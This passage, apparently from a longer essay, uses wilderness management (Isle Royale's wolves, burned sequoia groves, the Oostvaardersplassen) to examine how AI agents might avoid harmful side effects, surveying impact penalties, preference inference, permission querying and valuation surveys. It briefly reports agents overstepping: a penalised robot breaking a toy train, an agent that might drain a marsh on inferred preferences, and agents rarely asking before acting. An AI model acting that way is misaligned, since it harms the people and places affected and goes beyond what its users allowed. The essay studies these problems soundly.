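The strategy includes a flowchart for deciding what counts as a trammeling action. A manager first asks whether anyone had an opportunity for restraint. Climate change, drifting smog, and accidents such as oil spills and escaped campfires don't count, because nobody decided to inflict them on the wilderness.

If someone could have chosen not to act, the manager asks what the action was for. An action meant to manipulate plants, animals, soil, water or fire counts unless it is too small to be worth monitoring. Spraying weeds counts, but pulling up a few by hand doesn't. An action with any other purpose counts only if its effect on the ecosystem is foreseeable and substantial. Building a trail around a rock slide usually doesn't count, but routing one through the habitat of a sensitive alpine butterfly does.

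An action can count as manipulation even if it is well-intentioned or legally required. Restoring habitat for an endangered species counts even where another law requires it, because the staff still choose what to do and how much. Hunting usually doesn't count, since a hunter kills individual animals without trying to change the population. But a state that raises hunting quotas to reduce the number of predators is manipulating the population.

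Nobody designed this test for AI agents, but it is easy to apply to the marsh. Installing scientific instruments isn't a trammeling action, so an agent that takes the long route to install its gauges has a count of zero. Pumping in water adds one to the count. The short route isn't meant to affect the birds, but a manager who could foresee the loss of ten pairs would probably count it too. The test still needs a baseline, because someone has to estimate how many pairs would have nested otherwise to say that the short route has an effect.

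### Counting decisions instead of damage

Managers keep separate counts of the actions they authorise, such as putting out a lightning fire, and those they don't, such as a fishing club secretly stocking a lake. Landres and colleagues recommend counting every action equally, whatever its size. Removing all the non-native fish from a lake counts the same as capturing a wolf to fit a radio collar.

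Some managers had built indices that included area, intensity and duration. A 2014 workshop of the agencies rejected this approach because the Untrammeled Quality is about whether people decide to manipulate a place, not how much they change it. Staff at the workshop also worried that managers would use a low score to justify one small action after another. But if every action counts equally, a manager can improve the figures by combining ten small sprayings into one big one.

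Every five years, managers compare the latest figures with those from the first year of monitoring and record whether each quality is improving, stable or declining. The wilderness as a whole counts as improving if more qualities are improving than declining. If the numbers are equal, the Untrammeled Quality, which reflects restraint, breaks the tie. A weed-spraying programme that degraded that quality, improved the Natural Quality and changed nothing else would therefore count as an overall decline. But if the agency also took down some old cabins, improving a third quality, the overall trend would be upward.

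A count of authorised actions in a wilderness reveals little by itself, as the figures for one real wilderness show. The National Wilderness Preservation System's *USFS Absaroka-Beartooth § Authorized Actions* covers nearly a million acres on the border of Montana and Wyoming. It lists 23 authorised actions and persistent structures for 2019 and a stable trend for both 2020 and 2025, but no figure for 2024. The strategy requires at least two data points for a trend, so the 2020 entry is probably a placeholder, and nobody can check the 2025 trend without the 2024 figure.

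Even a complete series would show only how often managers intervened. The number 23 could stand for 23 fires put out or 23 lakes stocked with fish, and it doesn't show what happened afterwards. The count also depends on chance. A manager who puts out 20 of 25 lightning fires one year and 20 of 200 in another has shown much more restraint in the second year, but the count is the same.

### Nineteen wolves for Isle Royale

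Isle Royale is a roadless island in Lake Superior, and 99% of the national park's land is legally wilderness. Wolves reached it over the ice around 1949 and lived by hunting moose. The population once reached about 50, but inbreeding and disease reduced it. Ice bridges to the mainland also became rarer as winters warmed, so few new wolves could arrive. By 2016 only two related wolves were left, and they weren't raising pups.

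While more wolves were still alive, researchers had argued about what to do. *Isle Royale researchers advocate for 'genetic rescue' of island wolves* (The Wildlife News, 2013) reports that some wanted to bring in new wolves because they thought non-intervention made little sense once people had altered every place on Earth. *The case for watchful waiting with Isle Royale's wolf population* (Mech, 2013) is a reply to the same researchers. Mech told National Geographic that the population had always been inbred, that it had produced pups that year, and that a changing climate might make ice bridges longer-lasting as well as rarer. He also thought that intervening would spoil a study of great scientific value.

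In June 2018, the National Park Service decided to bring 20 to 30 wolves to Isle Royale because it judged a natural recovery very unlikely (National Park Service, 2018). According to The Conversation, the agency had never before intervened in a designated wilderness to manipulate a predator-prey relationship. It moved 19 wolves from Minnesota, Ontario and Michigan between autumn 2018 and autumn 2019. The National Park Service's *Isle Royale Wolf Relocation* reports that another wolf died after reacting badly to the anaesthetic, one of the new arrivals walked back to the mainland over the ice, and eight wolves had died by autumn 2020, four of them killed by other wolves.

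The wolves have helped reduce the moose population, as the agency wanted. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) puts last winter's populations at 37 wolves and 524 moose, compared with about 2,000 moose in 2019. For the first time in 68 years, the researchers saw no calves during their count. Moose were also starving in 2023, according to Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Winter Study* (2023), so wolves weren't the only cause of the decline.

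The forest on Isle Royale hasn't recovered yet, although protecting it was a major reason for bringing in the wolves. Moose had browsed the young balsam firs heavily, and last year the trees grew only 2.7 centimetres on average, compared with about 20 in years when few moose are feeding on them. An agency that measured success by wolf numbers rather than fir growth would already consider the project a success.

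Herberg (2026), in *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study says*, reports that the island's wolves are already inbred but have a greater than 80% chance of lasting 20 years. Rolf Peterson, who has studied the island since the 1970s, told Bridge Michigan that people might have to bring in more wolves periodically to imitate the arrivals that ice bridges used to allow. An ice bridge formed for two weeks in early 2026, but the island already had a full population of wolves, so its formation couldn't test whether wolves from the mainland would have recolonised an empty island.

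The case doesn't fit the monitoring strategy neatly. Moving the wolves degrades the Untrammeled Quality. Landres and colleagues accept that returning wolves can improve the Natural Quality, but they advise against measuring that quality by counting native animals, because this would require a target number and nature has none. A manager who followed the advice might record harm to the Untrammeled Quality and no gain in the Natural Quality, unless the wolves appeared under "other features of value".

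It is also hard to say which state of Isle Royale is the natural one. According to Wydeven, caribou were the island's main grazing animal until the mid-1800s, and lynx were its largest predator. People eliminated both and may have introduced the moose. Restoring the island to its 1850 state would therefore mean removing the moose and the wolves. The National Park Service's *Making Management Decisions* quotes an earlier agency report that describes many such disputes as "a values conflict that science cannot resolve". The wolves' recovery hasn't resolved this dispute. In an interview that Fox News published after their numbers had grown, Kevin Proescholdt of the campaign group Wilderness Watch still called them an "artificial population".

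### Sequoias after a century without fire

Giant sequoias, which grow naturally only on the western slopes of California's Sierra Nevada, need fire. Heat opens their cones, and their seedlings grow best in sunlight on bare soil. Before the late nineteenth century, mild fires burned through most groves every decade or two, and Native Americans lit some of them. Federal agencies then put out nearly every fire for much of the twentieth century. Dead wood and smaller trees built up beneath the sequoias, and a severe drought from 2012 to 2016 made them easier to burn.

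The Park Service estimates that fires in 2020 and 2021 killed roughly 10,000 to 14,000 large sequoias, or 13% to 19% of all those in the world. Many of these trees had lived through dozens of earlier fires. Fire suppression had left much more to burn, and the drought and hotter summers also made the fires more severe.

Stopping fire suppression now doesn't return a grove to its condition before suppression began, because the dead wood is still there. California Fire Science Consortium's *Untrammeling the wilderness* summarises a 2024 paper which argues that excluding fire was itself an act of trammeling, and that managers may have to burn some wildernesses deliberately to undo it. That describes the forest reasonably well, but the agencies count trammeling differently. They count a deliberate burn as another trammeling action even when it undoes the effects of earlier suppression, and they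 don't count fires that people put out before Congress designated the wilderness. A manager who inherited a grove full of fuel and did nothing could therefore lose it to fire with no trammeling actions on record.

The rule about designation also excludes Indigenous burning before that date. Managers therefore don't have to treat that burning as damage, but the rule doesn't make it part of what they should preserve. The California Fire Science Consortium notes that critics say the ideal of untrammeled land ignores Indigenous people's role in looking after it. A tribe that resumed its traditional burning in a wilderness today would add to the count.

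The fires also led to a dispute about planting. According to LAist's *Wildfires Are Killing California's Ancient Giants. Can Seedlings Save The Species?* (2024), the Park Service is planting seedlings that may cope better with a hotter climate. It says too few seedlings have come up in some severely burned areas to replace the grove. Opponents say sequoias can regrow without planting. Wilderness Watch's *Wilderness is not a tree farm* reports that its staff found dead seedlings where the government had planted them and thriving ones where managers had left the land alone.

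This observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Park Service has most reason to plant where few seedlings have come up naturally. Those are likely to be the harshest sites, so planted trees might do worse there even if planting helps. A fair test would choose burned plots with few seedlings, plant a randomly selected half of them, and compare the two halves years later.

Each side accuses the other of ignoring evidence, and by 2026 they were arguing about much more than seedlings. The wildfire scientist Chad Hanson, in *A Shadowy “Coalition” is Destroying Giant Sequoia Groves on Public Lands* (2026), accuses the agencies and their partners of clearcutting old trees for money. Congress was considering the Save Our Sequoias Act, which would make logging and other work in the groves easier. The Star's *Large-scale restoration effort of California's giant sequoias launched* (2026)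 had already reported a new restoration programme in June.

The opponents have a good point about incentives. Wilderness Watch (2025) complains that the Forest Service has to justify its budget by reporting fires suppressed and acres treated. The agency therefore gets no credit for a fire it wisely left to burn. An AI agent rewarded for each acre it treated would have the same problem, and would hold back only if a penalty for trammeling outweighed the reward.

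### Hunger behind a fence

The Oostvaardersplassen is a reserve of about 56 square kilometres near Amsterdam, on land that Dutch engineers drained in 1968. A marsh formed while development was pending, and birds moved in. From 1983 managers released Heck cattle, Konik horses and later red deer, hoping they would keep the land open as wild grazers once did. The ecologist Frans Vera, who inspired the project, wanted natural processes to control the size of the herds.

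There were no wolves, and a fence kept the animals in. The government abandoned a planned corridor that would have let them walk to other reserves, so the main natural process left was winter hunger. After several mild winters, the reserve held more than 5,000 large animals. By the end of the hard winter of 2017–18, about 1,850 were left. Rangers had shot around 90% of the animals that died, judging them too weak to survive until spring. Protesters threw hay over the fence, and the province of Flevoland eventually ordered emergency feeding.

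Later in 2018 the province adopted a plan to cut the herds to about 1,100. Rangers shot many of the red deer and moved horses to other reserves, and managers have controlled the numbers since. Under the new policy, they kill healthy animals every year so that fewer starve, which seems kinder but gives up on letting the reserve run itself.

People had drained the reserve's land, chosen its species and built its fence. For an agent switched on in the autumn of 2017, the no-op would have meant leaving thousands of animals behind that fence with too little to eat. Under an inaction baseline, their deaths would not count as something the agent caused. Doing nothing is a poor default for someone who has taken over control, as with the car that crashes if its driver lets go of the wheel. A ranger who takes over the reserve also becomes responsible for the animals inside the fence.

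### Resist, accept or direct

American agencies now have a common vocabulary for places they can't keep as they were. *Resist-accept-direct (RAD)*, a 2020 Park Service report by Gregor Schuurman, Cat Hawkins Hoffman and colleagues, describes three responses to a change in an ecosystem. Managers can *resist* it, by trying to keep or restore conditions based on the past or on an acceptable present. They can *accept* it, by letting the ecosystem change without intervening. Or they can *direct* it, by steering the ecosystem towards new conditions they prefer.

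The table applies these options to the sequoias and to a hypothetical case in which the marsh is drying out permanently. These illustrative examples don't come from the framework.

| | Burned sequoia grove | Drying marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Replant sequoias and burn regularly to limit fuel | Pump in water to keep 100 pairs |
| Accept | Let shrubs take over where no seedlings come up | Let the number of pairs fall |
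| Direct | Plant trees suited to the climate expected in 2100 | Reshape the land for birds of dry grassland |

Accepting is the only option that involves no trammeling, but under the framework it is neither the default nor a failure to act. Managers are supposed to choose it deliberately, knowing what they will lose, and to reconsider as conditions change. They can also choose different options for neighbouring areas, such as resisting change in one famous grove and accepting it in ten others.

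Resisting change can be the wrong choice even where people love what they're trying to save. If a warmer climate will kill the new seedlings within fifty years, replanting the old grove costs money and interferes with the wilderness without preserving anything for long. But the options overlap. The Park Service's seedlings are meant to bring back a sequoia grove, which is resistance, but choosing them for a hotter climate is a small step towards directing the change.

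The framework requires managers to say which option they have chosen. This is useful because agencies can otherwise end up accepting a change by postponing the decision. On Isle Royale, nearly five years passed between public meetings about a rescue and the release of the first wolves, and by then almost none of the island's existing wolves were left. The framework doesn't rank the options, so somebody still has to decide what condition is acceptable and how much manipulation it justifies.

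### Whether leaving animals alone abandons them

The argument for intervening has so far been about populations and forests, but another argument is about individual animals. If a starving horse behind a fence deserves help, it is hard to see why a starving wild moose doesn't. Taylor's rule of non-interference forbids rescuing the moose, which some philosophers think is a serious mistake.

Some philosophers point to the number of animals that die young. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs over a lifetime and the number of frogs stays constant, about two of the offspring survive to replace their parents. The rest starve, dry out, fall ill or get eaten. Many small animals breed in roughly this way, so most of those ever born may live briefly and die badly. Oscar Horta, one of the main defenders of this argument, concludes that people should help wild animals when they can do so without causing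 greater harm. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), Jeff McMahan argues that there would be a reason to let predatory species disappear if this didn't do more harm than good.

How much suffering this involves is uncertain. Nobody knows whether a tadpole a few hours old can feel anything, and an egg that never develops presumably can't. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model that seemed to show that suffering must exceed enjoyment in nature. Zach Groff and Ng (2019) found a mistake in it and concluded that either could predominate. We can still think that a particular moose would be better off with food without proving that suffering predominates in nature.

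Clare Palmer accepts that animals' suffering matters but denies that it always creates a duty to help. *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) begins with two events. Thousands of wildebeest drowned while crossing a river in Kenya, and few people thought anyone should have stepped in. A few months later, people found starving horses on an English farm and were outraged. Wildebeest and horses can both suffer, so Palmer explains the different reactions by the animals' relations to people. Breeding and confinement had made the horses dependent. On this account, people have a duty not to harm any animal, but a duty to help one only when they have already harmed it or made it vulnerable.

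The animals at the Oostvaardersplassen belong with the horses, because people released them and fenced them in. The moose on Isle Royale are closer to the wildebeest, unless people brought their ancestors to the island. Critics can object that a drowning child has a claim on any stranger who could easily save it, whoever caused the danger, and ask why a drowning calf has none. Palmer's account fits common intuitions, but it answers that question less well. Like Taylor's duty of restitution, it would also require an agent to track who caused each harm.

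A more practical reply is that people don't know enough to help. Feeding the moose through one winter could leave more of them to starve in the next, and saving them from wolves would starve the wolves and their pups. Isle Royale gives this reply some support, since the firs still haven't recovered as hoped even though ecologists had studied the island for sixty years. Ignorance is a reason to start small and keep checking, but it doesn't rule out every intervention. Vaccine hidden in bait has eliminated rabies from foxes across much of western Europe. The campaign was mainly for people's benefit, but it also spared foxes a terrible death. This reply would also apply less to an agent that could predict the effects of its actions much better than ecologists can.

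Other philosophers appeal to respect for the animals' autonomy. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), compare communities of wild animals to sovereign nations. They argue that wild animals are competent to find food, avoid danger and raise their young, and that outsiders who took over these tasks would end the animals' own way of life. They still allow some help, much as one country may help another after an earthquake, provided it leaves the community able to run itself. Horta answers that a community in which nearly all the young die soon after birth looks more like a failed state than a sovereign one. This seems right about tadpoles, which have almost no chance to exercise any competence. The argument from autonomy works better for wolves and elephants, which live long enough to exercise theirs.

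### Pricing restraint and condition separately

These cases are difficult because restraint and the condition of a place are different quantities, and improving one can reduce the other. A single penalty for change measures only one thing, so it can't express how a designer wants to trade them off. An objective could instead include a term for each:

total = task reward − μ × manipulations by the agent − κ × loss of condition

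Here the agent loses μ points for each trammeling action and κ points for each nesting pair below the 100 it found. With μ at 10, the marsh agent gets the following scores.

| What the agent does | Task reward | Manipulations | Pairs lost | Score with κ at 1 | Score with κ at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the short route | 50 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Takes the long route | 45 | 0 | 10 | **35** | 25 |
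| Takes the long route and pumps in water | 40 | 1 | 0 | 30 | **30** |

The agent leaves the water alone when κ is below 1.5 and takes it over when κ is higher. With only the starting-state penalty, no weight could make the long route score best. The separate penalty on manipulation makes that possible, but the designer still has to decide whether ten pairs of birds are worth a set of pumps. A designer who cared about hunger as well as the number of animals would need a third term, since a cull can reduce suffering while adding a manipulation and leaving fewer animals.

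Instead of choosing weights, the designer could rank the considerations. An agent that always puts restraint first never pumps, even to save the last pair, while one that always puts condition first pumps whenever that would save even one nest. The tie-breaking rule in *Keeping It Wild 2* is a compromise, but it ignores how much is at stake on either side. A threshold would account for the stakes. For example, the agent could leave the water alone unless it predicted fewer than, say, 20 pairs, in which case it would ask the agency for permission to pump.

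The designer also has to decide how to count an intervention that never ends. Landres and colleagues let each agency set its own rules for counting dams and other structures that keep altering the water. Suppose the marsh agent faces the same choice every season, with κ at 1. Before the penalty for manipulation, pumping scores 5 points a season more than taking the long route alone. If installing the pumps counts as one manipulation, the agent loses 10 points once, recovers them after two seasons and is ahead from the third. If every season of pumping counts, it would fall 5 points further behind each season, so it never starts. If the wolves on Isle Royale need new arrivals every decade or two, the Park Service will likewise have to decide whether to count one rescue or a permanent programme of supplying wolves.

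## Learning what to leave alone from people and from the present state of the world

Someone has to supply the weights in such an objective, because no measure of change can be both safe and useful if it ignores what people value. A designer could choose the weights but may never have seen the marsh. Computer scientists have instead tried to learn what people value by looking at how they have arranged a place or by asking them. Economists have long surveyed people on what they would pay for a species or a place to continue existing. The computer scientists mostly tested their methods in small simulated rooms, so applying those methods to the marsh is an interpretation.

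### Why an intact vase is evidence

Amodei and colleagues suggested that the present state of things may reflect what people prefer. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. A robot that arrives later can infer this without having seen it, and can therefore infer that people wanted the vase to stay intact.

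The method reasons backwards from s₀, the state in which the robot starts. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time from an earlier state. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ stands for the weights. Alice usually takes the better action, but chooses almost at random when two actions are about equally good. For any θ, the robot can calculate how likely each possible past is and add up those that lead to the present:

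P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), summed over every past that ends in s₀

The robot searches for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. It then adds the inferred reward to its task reward, with a weight the researchers choose.

Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time by one of two equally short paths, and the vase stands on one of them. If Alice didn't care about the vase, it would survive all ten crossings with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If Alice did care and avoided it 99% of the time, it would survive with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. The vase is therefore about 900 times as likely to be intact if Alice cares about it.

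In the simplest experiment, the robot has to reach a door and the shortest path crosses the vase. A robot with only the task reward broke the vase, while robots with the inferred reward or an ordinary impact penalty went around it. The methods' results differed more in a room with a toy train. A robot penalised for any difference from the starting state broke the train to stop it moving. The inferring robot left the train running, because no particular train position helped to explain what it saw and so it gave position no weight. In another version, the train would stop without a new battery. The inferring robot saw that the train was running and that one battery had gone, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and supplied the next battery. The penalised robots treated using a battery as a side effect, and wouldn't supply one unless the task reward covered the train.

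The inference depends on where Alice started. In one room, the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and goal. It would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that Alice did. A robot that knew the starting point therefore put almost no weight on the vase and broke it. A robot told only that Alice could have started anywhere considered routes that would have hit the vase, and avoided it. The robot did better with less information about the past, which is a little worrying.

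The first version had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained models to simulate backwards from the present. Their method could reproduce some skills of simulated robots from a single snapshot. Household robots now use related ideas. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a robot that decides where to put new objects from how a person has arranged the others. But an arrangement reflects more than what its owner values. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) include practicality and the convenience of keeping often-used things within reach among the reasons for an arrangement.

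### A marsh nobody has touched

Most wild places are like the vase that Alice never went near. A marsh may be undrained for any of three reasons and can look the same in each case.

| Why nobody drained the marsh | What people may want | Evidence that would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Nothing in particular | No visitors, no disputes, no offers for the land |
| Inability | To drain it | Failed ditches, old plans, applications for money |
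| Protection | To keep it | Laws, patrols, profitable offers refused |

People show that they want a marsh left alone only by protecting it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as something people chose from a set of possible states, such as a clean carpet that nobody has walked on. On that reading, an undrained marsh is evidence of a preference only if people could have drained it. Lindner, Shah and their co-authors give an indoor example of the same problem, in which Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They also warn that their algorithm could settle on a past in which nobody did anything. That would be an error for a room but may be true of a marsh, in which case the agent can't infer what people want from the marsh's current state.

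Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their method wouldn't learn that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it matters a great deal for an AI that could affect clean water, pollinating insects or anything else people need but didn't arrange.

The method could even favor draining the marsh. In another experiment, the robot had no task reward but saw two apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. In the same way, an agent that found three of a valley's four marshes drained could infer that the farmers wanted marshes drained, and drain the fourth. Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should take up inferred tasks. For wild land, it would be safer to use the inferred weights only to rule out actions.

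Outside evidence could distinguish the three reasons, though some of it is weak. A fence shows that somebody wanted to keep people out, or animals in, but not why. Wildlife has flourished in the Korean Demilitarized Zone and around Chernobyl, but the barriers there exist because of an unfinished war and radiation. A law is better evidence because it usually states its purpose, but a government gives up little by protecting land that nobody else wants. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff showed in *High and Far* (2009) that most countries' protected areas are disproportionately on high, steep and remote land, much of which people might have left alone anyway.

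The best evidence that people want something left alone is that they knowingly gave something up to keep it that way. If a county refuses $2 million for a marsh from a company with the machinery to alter it, the county could have had the marsh altered and probably wasn't indifferent to it. But it might have wanted the marsh for flood control, or disliked the company. Researchers can remove such doubts in the laboratory. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, hold a robot's motion constant while a person moves an object, so only the object can explain the change. Nobody can do this with a county, but an agent could compare the county's decisions. If the county refused the money for the marsh and then sold a dry field to the same company, it probably cares about the marsh.

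A place can be valuable even when there is little evidence that people value it. In the 1950s, American conservationists persuaded Congress to drop a planned dam at Echo Park, in Dinosaur National Monument. They resisted a dam at Glen Canyon much less, and few of them had seen that canyon. The Sierra Club later published a book of photographs of the flooded canyon called *The Place No One Knew*. An agent working from the record in 1956 would have learned that people cared more about Echo Park, but it could not have learned what they would have wanted if they had visited both.

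### Asking before changing anything

An agent that can't infer what people want can ask them, but nobody has time to answer a question about everything it might change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions to ask. They classify the features of the world as free, locked or unknown. The agent may change free features, must not change locked ones, and treats unknown ones as locked until a person says otherwise.

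In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving a box that may hold something fragile or opening a door. The robot works out its best plan for each relevant combination of answers the person could give about what it may change. It considers asking only about features that at least one of those plans would change. It never asks about another box in the room, because it would leave that box alone whatever the person said.

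If the robot can ask only a few questions, it chooses the ones with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most reward it might miss by not asking something else. Suppose the marsh agent can earn 45 points by the long route, 47 by an old causeway and 50 through the reeds. It needs permission for the causeway and the reeds, but may ask about only one. If it asks about the causeway and the answer is no, it misses 5 points if the reeds would have been allowed. If it asks about the reeds and the answer is no, it misses only 2 if the causeway would have been allowed. These are the worst cases, so it asks about the reeds. In tests on simulated floors with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took less time. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent has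 no plan it knows to be safe. The agent then asks as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

Locking every feature the agent doesn't know it may change comes closer to non-interference than penalizing change does, because no task reward is large enough to unlock a feature. But this protects only features on the agent's list, and it relies on the person knowing enough to answer well. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user knows what is in each box, but the owner of a marsh may not know what lives in the reeds. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask, separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. The owner can give permission, but the agent may have to get the fact from an ecologist.

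People also give permission carelessly. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could write rules in advance for what an agent was allowed to do. Most of their rules required the agent to ask each time, and participants then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. A warden answering the fortieth question of the day might do the same. Current agents may also fail to ask at all, since *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they rarely asked for clarification when users left the limits of a task unclear.

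### Learning a separate penalty

An agent can learn from people's feedback instead of getting permission in advance. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the agent keeps its original task reward and learns a second function that predicts the penalty for side effects. A person may approve or reject individual actions, stop the agent and correct it, or demonstrate the task. The agent uses this feedback to estimate the penalty in situations that nobody has judged.

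The agent then plans by first finding the most task reward it could earn. It next chooses the plan with the lowest predicted penalty among those that fall short of this maximum by no more than a fixed amount, called the *slack*. To find the slack needed to avoid all side effects, the designer compares the best reward with and without the harmful actions. Suppose the marsh has no causeway and the person objects only to the short route. The best reward is 50 with the short route and 45 without it, so the slack has to be 5.

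This removes the need for an exchange rate between birds and points, but the slack doesn't depend on how much harm is at stake. An agent with a slack of 5 takes the long route whether that saves ten pairs or one, and an agent with a slack of 4 takes the short route even if every bird in the marsh dies. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), a survey of such methods by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, says that the approach doesn't suit safety-critical harms because it puts the task first. The loss of a species' last population seems to be such a harm.

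They tested the method on a simulated robot that could dirty a rug while pushing a box and a simulated car that could splash pedestrians. Corrections taught the agent most efficiently, but they require someone to watch it constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator never went. All kinds of feedback worked worse when the agent's description of the world left out the feature that mattered, such as the floor surface.

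The method also assumes that side effects appear immediately. A person watching the agent wade through the reeds sees bent stems, but not the nests that birds abandon a week later. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose where to ask for feedback and in what form, weighing what it would learn against the effort for the person. It still assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, which is reasonable when the agent breaks a vase but not when harm to a marsh takes a week to appear.

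### Weighing what happens to others

The penalties based on reachability measure what the agent itself can still do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look at what others can still do after the agent has finished. Leaving out discounting, the agent's total is:

total reward = α₁ × the agent's own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of others

They call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. In one test, two agents need the same key. If the first agent returns it, that agent loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90. With α₁ set to 1, the first agent returns the key when α₂ is above 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, it lets the second agent go first, which moves 8 points from itself to the second agent.

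Another example shows the danger of a high coefficient. A gardener loses 20 points whenever someone walks on the flowers, which lie on the shortest path to an exit. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for the gardener tramples them, and one with a coefficient of 1 goes around. With a coefficient of 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence that also keeps out another walker, because it counts that walker's trampling as a loss of 200 points. The higher coefficient leads the agent to prevent harm by others as well as avoid causing it. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a formula that gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start, which would presumably remove the reason to build the fence.

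Unusually for this field, they want the "others" to include processes such as climate and waterways. But the formula requires estimates of what each of these others gains or loses, and they say they haven't addressed how to get realistic estimates or how to compare rewards on different scales. A heron plausibly gains from eating a frog, and the frog loses, but it is much harder to say what a river gains. An earlier method in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) projects the agent's own rewards onto others, but a robot doesn't eat frogs, so its own rewards wouldn't reflect what a heron loses when the frogs are gone.

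The follow-up, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues' *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), concentrates on people. It suggests giving different groups different weights, giving extra weight to whoever is worst off, or combining the views within a group by vote. These are sensible ways to share a kitchen, the paper's example, but always favouring the worst off may not suit a marsh, where an agent might spend the whole season helping tadpoles.

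### What people say they would pay

Economists have a more direct way to put a number on such losses. In 1967 John Krutilla pointed out that some people value knowing that a wilderness exists even though they would hate to go there. People can hold this *existence value* without buying anything, so market prices don't reflect it. In a *contingent valuation* survey, interviewers describe a programme and ask whether people would pay a stated amount for it. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked about a thousand American households whether they would pay a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. The median amount households were willing to pay was about $31, which came to $2.8 billion when multiplied by some 91 million households.

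People's answers about what they would pay often barely change with the quantity, which makes such figures hard to use for setting κ, the weight on each lost pair of birds. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. Per household, that is 4 cents a bird in the smallest case and about 0.04 cents in the largest, so a designer who used the smallest case would set κ roughly 90 times higher.

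Exxon paid for that study, which also told respondents that even the largest number was only about 2% of the birds, and this may have made the three cases seem alike. In 1993 a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, but it wanted evidence that answers varied with quantity. Some later surveys provide it, though people rarely offer ten times as much for ten times as many birds. Someone who says $80 may just be expressing support for birds, so the answer is good evidence that people mind the loss but not of how much they mind it. It would therefore be more useful to an agent deciding whether to lock a feature than to a designer setting κ.

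In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff rejects the practice of asking people what they would pay to protect nature. He argues that people who say a species should survive are judging as citizens what is right, not reporting what they want as consumers. A court doesn't decide guilt by asking jurors how much they would pay for a conviction. Some respondents refuse to name a price for this sort of reason, and researchers often exclude their replies as "protest" answers, which removes from the results the people who most firmly believe that the marsh is not for sale.

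Economists can reply that they claim to measure only how much a loss matters to people, not intrinsic value, and that a loss without a figure often counts as zero. That is a fair defence in a lawsuit over damages. It doesn't help a designer who believes the marsh has intrinsic value, because the survey result would fall if people lost interest in the marsh, but its intrinsic value wouldn't. The other methods have the same limit because they are also based on what people want.

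People's views could still be evidence of intrinsic value, as a witness's statement is evidence of a crime. If so, it would make sense to ask people who know the marsh well what they think anyone owes it, and to let them hear each other's arguments. The result would probably be a few rules with reasons, which would be more useful for locking features than for setting a price.

### Who answers, and who can't

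Most of these methods treat the people concerned as a single user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders who never dealt with it. For the marsh, these bystanders might include a farmer downstream, visiting birdwatchers and a tribe with hunting rights. The owner's permission doesn't settle what the agent may do to them.

Inferring preferences from the present state has a less obvious bias, because only people with the power to shape a place leave their preferences in it. An agent that studied Glacier National Park would find no Blackfeet hunting there and might infer that people wanted it that way. Surveys of what people would pay have a similar bias, since people with little money can't offer much, however much they care. In 1994, residents of Jalsindhi, an Indian village that a dam was going to flood, wrote to their state's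 chief minister to ask what price he put on their gods and kin.

Surveys can't include people who aren't born yet, and the people they do include may not know what has been lost. If the agency surveyed local people every twenty years and updated the weights, each survey would reach people who had grown up with fewer birds, and the objective would reflect their shifted baseline. An agent could also learn from where birds choose to nest that they avoid its pumps. This would show what the birds prefer, but not how much weight the agent should give their preferences.

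Some laws appoint people to represent a place. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people now act and speak for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and one by the government. An AI agent working there would at least know whom to ask, and the two representatives would have to answer on the river's behalf instead of their own.

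## Results from toy worlds to present-day agents

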